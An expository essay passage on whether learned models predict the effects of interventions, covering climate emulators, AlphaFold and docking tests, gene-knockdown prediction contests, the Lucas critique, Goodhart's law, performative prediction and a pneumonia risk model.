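### Learning from the record alone

Henn and colleagues compared eight models from six groups, all trained on ERA5 without such experiments. The models simulated the atmosphere of 1979–2024 from the observed sea temperatures. Most of them matched the average climate in ERA5 more closely than a physics-based model did, although that model had not been tuned to ERA5.

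Henn and colleagues then raised the sea temperature by 2 °C and by 4 °C. Three models predicted that the land would cool, and two predicted warming that was no greater over land than over the sea. NeuralGCM-HRD, which solves equations for the large-scale motion of the air and learns the rest, and DLESyM, which is fully learned, both came fairly close to the physics-based model.

DLESyM's result is the best evidence here that a fully learned model can get a plausible answer from the record alone, but it is unclear why DLESyM got that result. It fills in sea temperatures over land by interpolating between the coasts, and in the test these values also rose by 4 °C, while several other models kept theirs fixed. Henn and colleagues doubt that this accounts for all the differences between the models. None of these models had CO₂ as an input, so the test can't show whether they could separate the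 direct effect of CO₂ from the effect of sea temperature.

The ACE version in this comparison also underestimated the warming of recent decades, which a similar earlier version with CO₂ as an input had captured. Henn and colleagues attribute the underestimate to the missing CO₂ input. That suggests the earlier version got the trend right partly from the CO₂ level, an approach that works for the historical period but fails when CO₂ and sea surface temperature no longer rise together.

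### A test from 6,000 years ago

Some climates in the distant past differed from today's without being hotter than anything in the training data. About 6,000 years ago, the Earth's axis tilted slightly more than it does now, and the planet passed closest to the Sun in September instead of January, so the seasons differed in strength and timing. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (Subel and Zanna, 2026) used this period to test an ocean emulator that is separate from ACE.

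They trained the emulator on about 290 years of output from CESM2, a physics-based climate model, run under preindustrial conditions. They then gave it the winds, heat flows and sunlight from CESM2's simulation of 6,000 years ago. In any region, at most 0.01% of that simulation's temperatures and salinities fell outside the range of the training data, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation of warming from CO₂. The test was therefore whether the emulator could respond to a familiar range of conditions arranged in a new way.

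The emulator reproduced much of the pattern of change in CESM2. Its correlation with CESM2 was 0.84 for changes in the seasonal cycle of the tropical Pacific's surface temperature. Below the surface of the Pacific, the correlation for seasonal changes was 0.87, but the changes were only about two thirds as large as in CESM2. A network that received the winds and heat flows but not the ocean's previous state reached a correlation of only 0.27, so the emulator had learned something about how the ocean evolves.

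Between 200 and 1,000 m deep, the emulator's long-term temperature changes had a correlation of 0.01 with CESM2's. It missed a slow cooling that builds up over decades. Training rewards a network for predicting the next few months, and such a trend barely shows over that time. Subel and Zanna also found that versions with a smaller error on ordinary test data did not reliably respond better to the new conditions.

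This test compared the emulator's output with CESM2 simulations, not with physical traces of the ancient climate. It therefore measures how well an emulator copies a simulator in a new situation, and a simulator can also be wrong about the past.

### Two minimum requirements

Beucler and colleagues, several of whom work on ACE, propose two minimum requirements for using AI in climate modelling. First, a model must include influences such as greenhouse gases explicitly enough for people to change each one independently. Second, developers must test the model outside its training distribution, including on extremes and on histories that never happened.

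A separate CO₂ input is not enough to meet the first requirement. ACE2 and ACE2-SOM both had one, but changing it gave wrong answers because CO₂ had never varied on its own in the training data. Beucler and colleagues address this by asking that each influence's effect remain identifiable when it varies separately. The version trained on random CO₂ meets that standard for CO₂ and sea temperature, but not for other gases. An emulator can meet the second requirement more easily because its developers can run the simulator again to get the right answer, whereas a model trained on observations may have no right answer to be compared with.

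### Do physics-based models know the answer?

Nobody can check mechanistic models' projections against a climate that hasn't happened, either, and these models give different estimates of how much the Earth would eventually warm if CO₂ doubled. Clouds are a large source of that uncertainty because modellers have to approximate them.

Physics-based models disagree about the recent past as well. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with five learned models from Henn and colleagues' project. For monthly temperatures over land from 1979 to 2014, the physics-based models typically differed from one another by about 1.5 °C and the learned ones by about 0.9 °C. The physics-based models also had larger average errors.

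Some of the learned models' agreement comes from learning the same seasons from ERA5, their shared training data. When the sea was 2 °C warmer, their typical disagreement grew to about 1.2 °C, and some gave physically implausible answers. The learned models also understated extremes. Their hottest 1% of months were more than 1 °C cooler than those in the physics-based models, and their temperature range was narrower even than ERA5's.

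An emulator can't settle the disagreement among simulators, because it is trained to reproduce the output of one simulator. If SHiELD warms too much or too little when CO₂ rises, ACE will too. SHiELD's atmosphere also gains about 1.13 watts per square metre that its energy budget doesn't account for, and Clark and colleagues built this error into ACE's energy constraint so that the two models would match.

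## Can a learned model predict what happens when a gene is switched off?

Biologists can alter genes one at a time in real cells and record what happens, but nobody has written a mechanistic model that predicts how thousands of genes in a human cell respond to a change. Climate researchers, by contrast, have simulators but can't experiment on the planet. Biology also has the best-known example of a learned model that succeeded without a theory of its subject, the protein program AlphaFold.

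### What AlphaFold learned

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does, and finding it in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of the shapes in a blind international contest about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them.

The program learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had solved and placed in a public archive. For each new protein, it also uses the sequences of versions found in other species, which contain clues about the shape. Suppose that in humans the 12th amino acid of a chain is positively charged and the 80th is negatively charged, that in mice the charges are reversed, and that hardly any species has the same charge in both places. The two amino acids are probably neighbours in the folded protein, where opposite charges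 attract, although 67 others lie between them along the chain. A network trained on many such patterns alongside solved structures can predict a shape without calculating how the chain moves as it folds.

AlphaFold therefore answers a question about seeing, namely which shape goes with a sequence that evolution has produced. As Hansen and Succi objected, it doesn't show how the chain folds. It is also often unreliable when someone alters the sequence. Changing one amino acid can stop a protein from folding, yet AlphaFold commonly predicts almost the same shape for the altered sequence as for the original. Its developers warn users not to expect it to predict an unfolded structure for a sequence with a destabilising mutation. Google DeepMind later adapted AlphaFold into AlphaMissense, which estimates whether a mutation is likely to cause disease but not how it changes the protein's structure.

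### Drugs in a pocket that has changed

AlphaFold 3 and several similar programs predict how a protein and a drug fit together. Most drugs sit in a pocket on the protein's surface, held by attractions between their atoms and the amino acids that line the pocket. In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether four of these programs respond sensibly when the pocket changes. They used CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy.

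The researchers first replaced every amino acid lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest one, which removes most of the attractions that hold ATP in place. All four programs still put ATP in the pocket. They then filled the pocket with phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that leaves little room for ATP. Some programs moved ATP, but the predictions still tended to place it at the old site, and some contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. A third version, with amino acids chemically unlike the originals, gave similar results.

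The expectation that ATP would no longer bind in the usual way comes from chemistry, not from laboratory measurements of the altered enzymes, but predictions with overlapping atoms are wrong whether or not that expectation is correct. The programs probably failed because the archive they were trained on contains proteins with molecules bound to them and hardly any record of molecules that failed to bind. A program can therefore learn where a molecule usually sits without learning what would make it leave. Another 2025 study, by Peter Škrinjar and colleagues, found that such programs become less accurate as the pocket and the drug become less similar to those in the training data. Chemists can still use them to find where a familiar kind of drug binds, but whether a mutation will make a tumour resistant to the drug is a question about an intervention, and answering it takes other evidence.

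### How biologists turn down thousands of genes

Researchers hope to build "virtual cells", models that predict how a whole cell responds to an intervention such as switching off a gene. The data come from an experiment called Perturb-seq. An active gene produces RNA copies of itself, and the number of copies in a cell measures how active the gene is.

1. Biologists engineer cells to carry a disabled form of the gene-editing protein Cas9, which can find a stretch of DNA but can't cut it.
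2. Viruses deliver a short piece of RNA, called a guide, to each cell. The guide leads the disabled protein to the start of one gene, where it blocks copying. This method, CRISPR interference or CRISPRi, turns a gene down, often by a large amount, but doesn't always silence it completely. Biologists call the result a knockdown.
3. A machine separates the cells, labels the RNA from each one and sequences it. The result shows which guide the cell received and how many RNA copies of each gene it contained.
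4. Analysts compare the cells that received a given guide with control cells, whose guides match no gene.

Chance largely decides which guide enters each cell, so this is a randomised experiment with thousands of treatments. Researchers can compare the groups to estimate the distribution of gene activity under do(gene A turned down). Sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell with and without the knockdown.

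Laboratories can't switch off every combination of genes in every kind of cell. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form some 200 million pairs, and the same knockdown can have different effects in different kinds of cell. Several groups therefore built foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, from the RNA of millions of cells. Most of these cells had not been altered. Typically, some genes' activity is hidden during training, and the network learns to infer it from the activity of the others.

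A model trained only on observed gene expression may not reliably predict what happens when a gene is switched off, because a third gene that controls two others can make them rise and fall together even if neither affects the other.

### A rule that adds two effects

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) ran the most direct test of these models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They compared five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other neural networks (GEARS and CPA) with very simple rules. In their main dataset, biologists had increased the activity of genes instead of reducing it, targeting 100 genes singly and 124 pairs in K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells.

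The simplest serious rival was the additive rule. Let y(A) be the activity of some measured gene after biologists change gene A, and y(control) its activity in control cells, both on a logarithmic scale. Then

predicted y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

Suppose activity is measured on a scale where each extra unit means a doubling. The control value is 3, changing A raises it to 4, and changing B raises it to 5. The rule predicts 4 + 5 − 3 = 6 for changing both, which is three units above the control, or eight times the activity. The rule has no adjustable parameters and uses no data on paired changes.

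Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave the networks all 100 single-gene results and 62 of the pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random divisions of the data. They calculated the error as the square root of the summed squared differences between the predicted and measured activity of the 1,000 most active genes. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive rule. The ranking was the same when they used other sets of genes and when they measured the correlation between predicted and real changes.

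The effects of two genes don't always add up, because genes can interact. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues examined 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, and in 5,035 of them, about 4%, the real effect differed from the sum by more than chance would explain. The additive rule predicts no interactions, so a network could improve on it here, but none of the networks detected interactions better than a rule that always predicts no change from the control cells. That rule flags an interaction when two genes have strong separate effects, because "no change" is then far from the sum. It is sometimes right because in most real interactions the pair had a smaller effect than the sum.

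Several networks had learned something close to this crude rule. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT each made the same prediction whichever genes the biologists had changed.

The team also tested the networks on knockdowns of single genes missing from the training data, using three CRISPRi datasets from K562 cells and retinal RPE1 cells. There are no separate effects to add for these genes, so the team compared the networks with the average of all the training results and with a small linear model. The linear model describes each measured gene with ten numbers and each knocked-down gene with ten more, and it connects the two sets with a table of 100 weights. No network consistently outperformed either the average or the linear model.

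The same linear model consistently beat every other approach when its descriptions of the knocked-down genes came from knockdown experiments in the other cell line. Replacing the model's own descriptions of the measured genes with ones that scGPT or scFoundation had learned from millions of mostly unaltered cells brought no consistent gain. In this test, the linear model, with its table of 100 weights, gained more from intervention data than from a much larger set of observations.

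Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the networks' developers to check the code, so a simple mistake in running the models is less likely. But they used only four datasets and didn't remove experiments in which the knockdown might have failed.

### Which errors should count?

Some researchers objected that the fault lay with the measure of error, not the networks. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* tests 13 measures on 14 datasets by comparing a prediction that should score well with predictions that carry no information about the particular gene. A useful measure should score the two very differently, but several common ones, including mean squared error, often didn't.

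When prediction error is summed over every gene, most of it is measurement noise, so a network can look no better than an average even if it has learned a lot. Suppose a knockdown changes 30 genes out of 10,000 by one unit each, and random measurement error adds an average squared error of 0.04 per gene. A perfect prediction then has a total squared error of 10,000 × 0.04 = 400, while a prediction of no change has 400 + 30 = 430, only 7.5% more. Over just the 30 affected genes, the totals are 1.2 and 31.2.

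With measures that gave more weight to the affected genes or compared rankings, the networks beat the average, the control cells and simple linear models, but they beat the additive rule only in some cases. These results are evidence against the claim that the networks learn nothing, but they don't change the result for pairs of genes. Measures that concentrate on the affected genes can also miss changes that a network wrongly predicts in other genes.

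Measures can also make weak predictions look good. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) studied ten datasets and found that existing methods mostly captured a response common to all the knockdowns in a dataset. In the RPE1 data, 46% of the altered cells were in the resting phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of the control cells. The researchers attribute this to the many knockdowns that damage chromosomes, which makes RPE1 cells stop dividing. The difference was much smaller in K562 cells, which lack p53, a protein involved in that response. In other datasets, the biologists had chosen genes with related functions, which also makes the results similar.

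A model that predicts "this cell has stopped dividing" for every gene will correlate well with most of the measurements, but it won't help a biologist who wants to know how the effect of switching off one gene differs from that of another. Viñas Torné and colleagues tested three established methods on genes that were not in the training data. On a common correlation measure, predicting the average altered cell beat all three methods on every dataset. The task was much harder when they scored only the effects specific to each gene, although some methods partly recovered the effects of groups of genes that work together.

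*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and three simple baselines, and found that the same predictions can score well on one measure and poorly on another. For blood donors unlike those in the training data, all nine had correlations above 0.9 with the measured responses, but only about 35% of the 50 genes that each predicted to change most were among the real top 50. For drugs with unfamiliar chemical structures, two of the nine predicted the direction of change correctly about 81% of the time, but the changes they predicted were less than 30% of the real size. Someone choosing a drug target needs to know which genes respond, and a model can have a high correlation without identifying them.

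### The first Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, tried to settle such questions with a public contest. For the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge it knocked down 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, released some of the results for training and kept others secret. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions.

Arc scored the models on whether a predicted response resembled the real response to switching off that gene more than the responses to switching off others, whether it identified the genes that changed, and how large its average error was across all genes. Almost every model did worse than the baseline on average error. The rules didn't penalise scores below the baseline, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures. One team also showed that exaggerating the predicted changes raised the first score. Arc responded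 during the contest by adding a prize based on seven measures.

In Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the organisers conceded that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all measures. The winners, from the company BioMap, combined a pretrained network with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training experiments. They reported that purely AI-based approaches "did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on two of the challenge's three scores. The third-placed team used a statistical method that combined knockdown results from other cell lines, giving more weight to similar lines.

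Small models also did well. One from the Saez Lab, which trained in minutes, came 14th, according to *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*. But the prize for the broadest performance went to Altos Labs, whose neural network was trained on about seven million cells and then on data closer to the task. Size was therefore not enough, but the contest doesn't show that large networks are useless.

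### Six cell lines that no one had seen altered

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes the harder task that Arc set for 2026. Arc knocked down genes in six human cell lines from different tissues, kept all the results secret and released no training set. For each line, teams received measurements of unaltered cells and a list of 300 genes whose knockdown effects they had to predict. They could train on any other data. Arc used three lines for a live validation leaderboard and the other three for the final test. Arc chose this task because many important cells, such as rare types or diseased cells that don't survive well in a dish, are difficult or impossible to experiment on directly.

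Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, a paper by one of the competing teams, explain the scoring. The grader calculates six measures and converts each one to a common scale:

scaled score = (model − baseline) / (repeat − baseline)

The baseline predicts the average response of all 300 knockdowns for every gene. The repeat uses one half of the real cells to predict the other half. A score of 0 means the model is no better than the baseline, and 1 means it is as good as doing the experiment again. On the measure of whether responses can be told apart, the baseline gets about 0.50 and the repeat about 0.955, so a model with a raw result of 0.88 scores (0.88 − 0.50) / (0.955 − 0.50), or about 0.84. The final score is the average of the six scaled measures, not the percentage of genes predicted correctly.

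Half of the 1,458 teams on the validation leaderboard scored 0.071 or less, and 540 scored below zero. Those 540 would have scored higher by predicting the average response, though no team could calculate that average exactly because Arc had kept the measurements secret. On the final test, which used three different cell lines, the best score among 807 teams was 0.4399. A laboratory at Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, came first. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second, and X-team, from the drug company Xaira Therapeutics, came third.

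| What the grader measures | Illumina | FlowState | X-team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the 300 responses apart | 0.831 | 0.836 | 0.735 |
| Average activity across genes | 0.684 | 0.363 | 0.468 |
| Size of change in the affected genes | 0.440 | 0.329 | 0.304 |
| Affected genes found before too many directions are wrong | 0.429 | 0.313 | 0.319 |
| Direction of change, with a penalty for false alarms | 0.191 | 0.169 | 0.066 |
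| Overlap between predicted and real lists of affected genes | 0.064 | −0.002 | 0.067 |
| Final score | 0.4399 | 0.3348 | 0.3263 |

The best models could usually tell which knockdown produced which response, but they were hardly better than the baseline at listing the affected genes. A biologist could use such predictions now to rank 300 genes by the similarity of their effects, but not to learn exactly which genes a knockdown will affect.

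### How the leading teams worked

The clearest account of the leading methods is DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report. According to its headline, the top seven teams all used real experiments to find the answers, but the article supports this only for the first six. The seventh team, from the University of Texas at Austin, has not fully disclosed its method, though a member wrote on social media that it had modelled public data.

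The six teams started from the same idea. Other laboratories had already knocked down most of the 300 genes in other cells: 277 of them in K562 cells, and 298 in two other common lines. A team could look up what happened there and adjust the result to the new cell line. For example, suppose that turning down some gene changed another gene's activity by −1.0, −0.8 and −0.2 units in three known cell lines, and that the new line's unaltered cells resemble those lines to degrees that justify weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The prediction for the new line is

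0.5 × (−1.0) + 0.3 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.78

The teams differed in their data and in how they made the adjustment. Illumina used its own Billion Cell Atlas, which records the effects of altering genes in more than 200 disease-related cell lines, and weighted each past experiment statistically. FlowState, which had no laboratory or pretrained foundation model, converted 222 public datasets from 128 studies and 86 cellular settings to a common format. This took much of the effort because laboratories use different methods and even different names for genes. Separate parts of FlowState's model then predicted the direction of each change, its size and the variation between individual cells. X-team combined the output of a large foundation model, trained on more than 37 million cells, with existing knockdown results and corrected it statistically.

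Wang and colleagues' own entry shows how well a team can score by using responses already measured in other cell lines. AI agents did most of the research, running 4,550 experiments in about a month for about $7,700. Averaging the responses in related public cell lines scored 0.108 on the validation leaderboard, better than more than half of the teams. Giving more weight to similar cell lines and enlarging the predicted effects raised the score to 0.132. A model that predicted the size of each response separately from its direction helped raise it to 0.179, the largest single gain. The final entry scored 0.234 on the validation leaderboard and 0.220 on the test lines, which put it 102nd.

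This approach is limited because it can only carry over what cells have in common. DeepTech深科技 reports that Arc analyzed the ten best models on the validation lines. Each team's predictions for the same knockdown in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 in the real experiments. The models also predicted too many changes. A real knockdown typically altered 22 to 44 genes significantly, while Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500. David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said at the award event that the models don't yet add much information beyond a direct measurement in another cell line.

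Scores were also lower in U-87MG, a brain-tumour cell line. A knockdown there altered a median of 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two test lines.

### More parameters or more experiments?

Illumina beat FlowState by 0.105, while only 0.020 separated second place from seventh. That gap is consistent with Illumina's large collection of experiments being the decisive advantage. Illumina (2026) credited the atlas in the headline of its announcement, but it sells sequencing equipment and so has a commercial interest in that explanation. The contest can't confirm it, because Illumina's methods also differed from its rivals', and nobody entered the same method with only public data. FlowState's second place shows only that a team can do well without private experiments.

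The evidence against relying on model size alone is more consistent. X-team had data from 37 million cells but finished behind two people using public data. The gap of 0.0085 is small, though, and changing only how a model generates individual cells from the same average prediction can move a score by 0.004. Wang and colleagues tried networks with up to 190 million parameters and an existing foundation model, but none replaced their simpler pipeline. They caution that these alternatives had to beat a method their system had been tuning for weeks. New knockdown data did help, with six added datasets accounting for about 60% of one late improvement.

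Data in which the causes varied independently made the difference for the climate emulator in the previous section, and knockdown experiments provide such data for cells. These experiments can also be combined with large models. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 1 December 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that learned from 564 million cells and was then trained further on 15,905 interventions in 235 cell lines, including drugs and immune signals as well as gene knockdowns. Because most models reproduce the common response, the researchers trained CellGemma to predict how each response deviates from the average. Across 32 tests, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal on a measure of gene changes, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best published model of similar scope.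 The design doesn't separate the effect of the model's size from that of the interventions or the new training target.

Some thyroid tumours carry too little of the surface protein GPNMB for engineered immune cells to recognise them. The CellGemma team also used the model to look for ways to raise GPNMB, simulating knockdowns across the genome and the effects of 15,000 drug-like compounds. They then tested promising candidates that were absent from the training data. Some compounds raised GPNMB on tumour cells and helped the immune cells kill them, but the effects varied between cell lines. A model used this way can save work even if it is wrong about most candidates, because researchers test them in the laboratory before any patient receives one.

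## Why do predictions fail once people act on them?

People react to predictions, unlike cells and storms. Drivers avoid a road when they hear that it is jammed, firms buy machines early when they expect a tax break to end, and doctors change a patient's treatment after seeing a risk score. The commuter with the umbrella could rely on any accurate forecast because umbrellas don't affect rain, but in economics and medicine, a prediction often leads to actions that change the behaviour that produced the data.

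### Inflation and unemployment

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips found, in nearly a century of British data, that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Economists built similar relations, called Phillips curves, into the large statistical models they used to advise governments. Those models implied that a country could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting higher inflation. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a model could forecast well and still be useless for judging such a policy.

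Lucas imagined firms that see the price of their own product rise but can't yet tell whether customers want more of it or whether all prices are rising. It pays to produce more only if customers want more. Because the firms can't be sure, they raise output somewhat whenever prices rise faster than they expected:

output above trend = s × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose s is 0.5, and inflation has averaged 2% for so long that everyone expects 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above its trend and unemployment is low. In a year with no inflation, output is 1% below its trend. An economist who fits a line to these records gets

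output above trend = 0.5 × actual inflation − 1

The line fits perfectly and will forecast next year well. Now suppose the government raises inflation to 6% and keeps it there. The line predicts that output will stay 2% above its trend. This is right in the first year, while people still expect 2% inflation. Once they expect 6%, output returns to its trend, and the country has high inflation with no extra jobs. The line's intercept of −1 came from people's expectations under the old policy, and under the new policy it is −3.

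The slope depends on policy too. In Lucas's model,

s = β × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where β is how strongly firms respond when they believe that their own product has become more valuable, τ² is how much individual prices vary relative to one another, and σ² is how unpredictable the general price level is. If β, τ² and σ² are all 1, s is 0.5. If erratic policy raises σ² to 3, firms learn that a price rise is usually just inflation, and s falls to 0.25.

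Lucas made the same argument about tax credits, with which a government pays part of the cost of new machines. If firms believe that a credit is permanent, they have no reason to hurry, because machines will be just as cheap next year. If they know that it will soon end, they buy now. With a cost of capital r of 14% a year and machines that lose a fraction δ of 15% of their value each year, Lucas calculated that switching on a short-lived credit raises the desired stock of machines by more than a permanent one does, by a factor of

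(2 + r − δ) / (r + δ) = 1.99 / 0.29 ≈ 7

This figure is rough because it assumes that firms adjust within a year. But it means that a model with the right equation for investment can still be off by a factor of several if it leaves out what firms expect.

Economic forecasters of the time often refitted their equations and shifted them to cancel out recent errors. Lucas agreed that this produced good short-term forecasts and said it would be foolish to keep using old relations when new ones fit better. But he argued that if a model's parameters keep drifting, its short-term accuracy is no evidence that it can predict the long-run effects of an untried policy. He recommended estimating how people's behaviour varies with the government's policy rules. This is feasible only if people know the rules, so he concluded that policymakers who want to predict citizens' responses "must take the latter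 into their confidence".

Lucas's argument shows that a relation can shift when policy changes, but not how far or how fast. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together in many countries, which the old Phillips curves had not predicted. Keynesian economists questioned whether changed expectations were the main reason, and tried to test how much behaviour had shifted when policy did. Lucas's example assumes that people come to understand the new policy. If they take years to do so, the old relation may be a fair guide in the meantime. Lucas considered that hope misleading, because people respond to some changes at once and the damage from a slow shift is still a result of the policy.

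### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. They could measure that amount in several ways, and each bank tended to choose the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown was most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

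Goodhart described the pattern at a conference in Sydney that year. His law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." In his own account, reprinted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, unlike Lucas's critique. People now usually quote a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

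Some of the breakdown may have been bad luck. The oil shock of 1973–74 disturbed every economic relation, and a central bank that picks the steadiest of several relations is partly picking one that has held by chance. But once that luck ended, the chosen measure should have been only about as unreliable as the others. Pressure from the target better explains why it did worse. If a central bank restricts one kind of deposit, commercial banks can offer customers another kind that does the same job. Goodhart adds that officials who have set a target have a reason to change their own behaviour, or to overlook manipulation, so that they can report success.

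### A road that responds to its own forecast

Lucas and Goodhart were writing about governments, but the same problem arises whenever an organisation uses a learned model to make decisions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. The paper replaces this with D(θ), the distribution that results when someone uses a model with parameters θ. In the notation of the first section, this is the distribution under do(model = θ), because putting a model into use is an intervention.

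Suppose a traffic service announces a travel time of θ minutes for a road, and the real travel time is then

60 + ε × θ

If ε is −0.5, each extra minute in the announcement takes half a minute off the real time, because some drivers go another way. Before the service announces anything, the trip takes 60 minutes, so the service fits its model to those records and announces 60. Many drivers avoid the road, and the trip takes 30 minutes. The service refits and announces 30, the drivers come back, and the trip takes 45. Further refitting gives trips of 37.5 and then about 41 minutes, and the forecast settles at 40, where the announced and real times match.

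Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it has the lowest average error of any model on the data that its own use produces. A model that was accurate on past data may not be stable. The announcement of 60 minutes was perfectly accurate for the road before drivers heard it, and wrong by half an hour as soon as they did.

Refitting doesn't always settle. If ε is −1 and the service starts by announcing 20 minutes, the trip takes 40. It then announces 40, the trip takes 20, and the forecast alternates between the two for ever without reaching the stable value of 30. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting settles on a single stable model if

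ε < γ / β

ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, regardless of direction. γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. In the road example, each one-minute change in the announced travel time must change the real travel time by less than a minute.

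A stable forecast may not exist. Suppose every driver avoids the road if the service announces at least a 50% chance of a jam, and every driver takes it otherwise. A forecast of 100% then produces an empty road and a forecast of 0% produces a jam, so refitting alternates between the two. Every other forecast is also wrong, and the service does best by announcing 50% every day.

A stable model can also differ from the model with the smallest error after people respond. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges more interest to customers whom its model rates as likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a risky customer's chance of default is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the bank's forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because 70 + 0.2 × 25 = 75. But if the bank forecasts 83%, about 77% of these customers default, and the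 average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. The forecast is now too high, but the error is smaller because more customers default, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that stable models can be far from the one with the smallest error, and give conditions under which developers can search for that one directly.

Later research mostly tries to make refitting settle in more situations. One method, reviewed in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), penalises large changes from one version of a model to the next. If the traffic service with ε = −1 moves only halfway from its old forecast of 20 towards the observed 40, it reaches the stable forecast of 30 in one step. The review warns that some methods may favour models under which the data vary less, which can increase bias. *Performative Prediction with Neural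 Networks* (2023) extends the analysis to neural networks by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions, not to its internal parameters. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the earlier step of detecting whether a model's own predictions are causing the data to drift. A traffic service would need to know this before attributing its errors to other causes, such as the weather.

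Performative prediction needs less theory than Lucas's approach, because it doesn't have to explain why drivers change route. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) contrasts it with research on people who alter their own data to get a better result, such as loan applicants who close credit lines. That research starts from what people want, whereas performative prediction starts from the assumption that their response varies smoothly with the model. It also makes the strong assumption that the same model always produces the same data. This can fail if, for example, drivers learn that a forecast tends to swing back and forth, because they may stop believing it.

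### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether learned models could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. The researchers scored models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset a neural network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

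The project chose logistic regression anyway, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Another of the project's learning programs produced readable rules, one of which stated that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used this prediction to choose whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that lowered their risk.

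The researchers reasoned that the neural network must have learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that one error, perhaps by leaving asthma out of the data, but they could not tell which other errors the network contained. Pregnant women, for instance, may also do well because doctors treat them aggressively. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer, readable model to 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. It scored 0.857, slightly better than the other methods they tried, and again associated asthma with lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect the explanation is the same.

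In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired version of such a model as correct for health insurers, who need to know how patients will fare if doctors carry on as before. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs the risk under do(treat at home), but the records contain few asthmatics whom doctors treated that way. Experiments could supply those cases, but Caruana and colleagues note that randomising patients' care for this purpose is usually unethical.

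### Accurate models that do harm

The asthma model never reached patients. When a hospital does use a harmful model, later tests may not expose the harm, and can even show that the model has become more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* gives an example with radiotherapy for patients in the last stage of cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital reserves it for patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited.

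The numbers in this table are invented. In the first half, a hospital has 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours. The second half shows the opposite case, in which doctors start giving a preventive drug to the 100 patients with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack.

| | Before doctors use the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancer:** slow tumours, alive after six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
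| Fast tumours, alive after six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC of the survival model | 0.60 | 0.71 |
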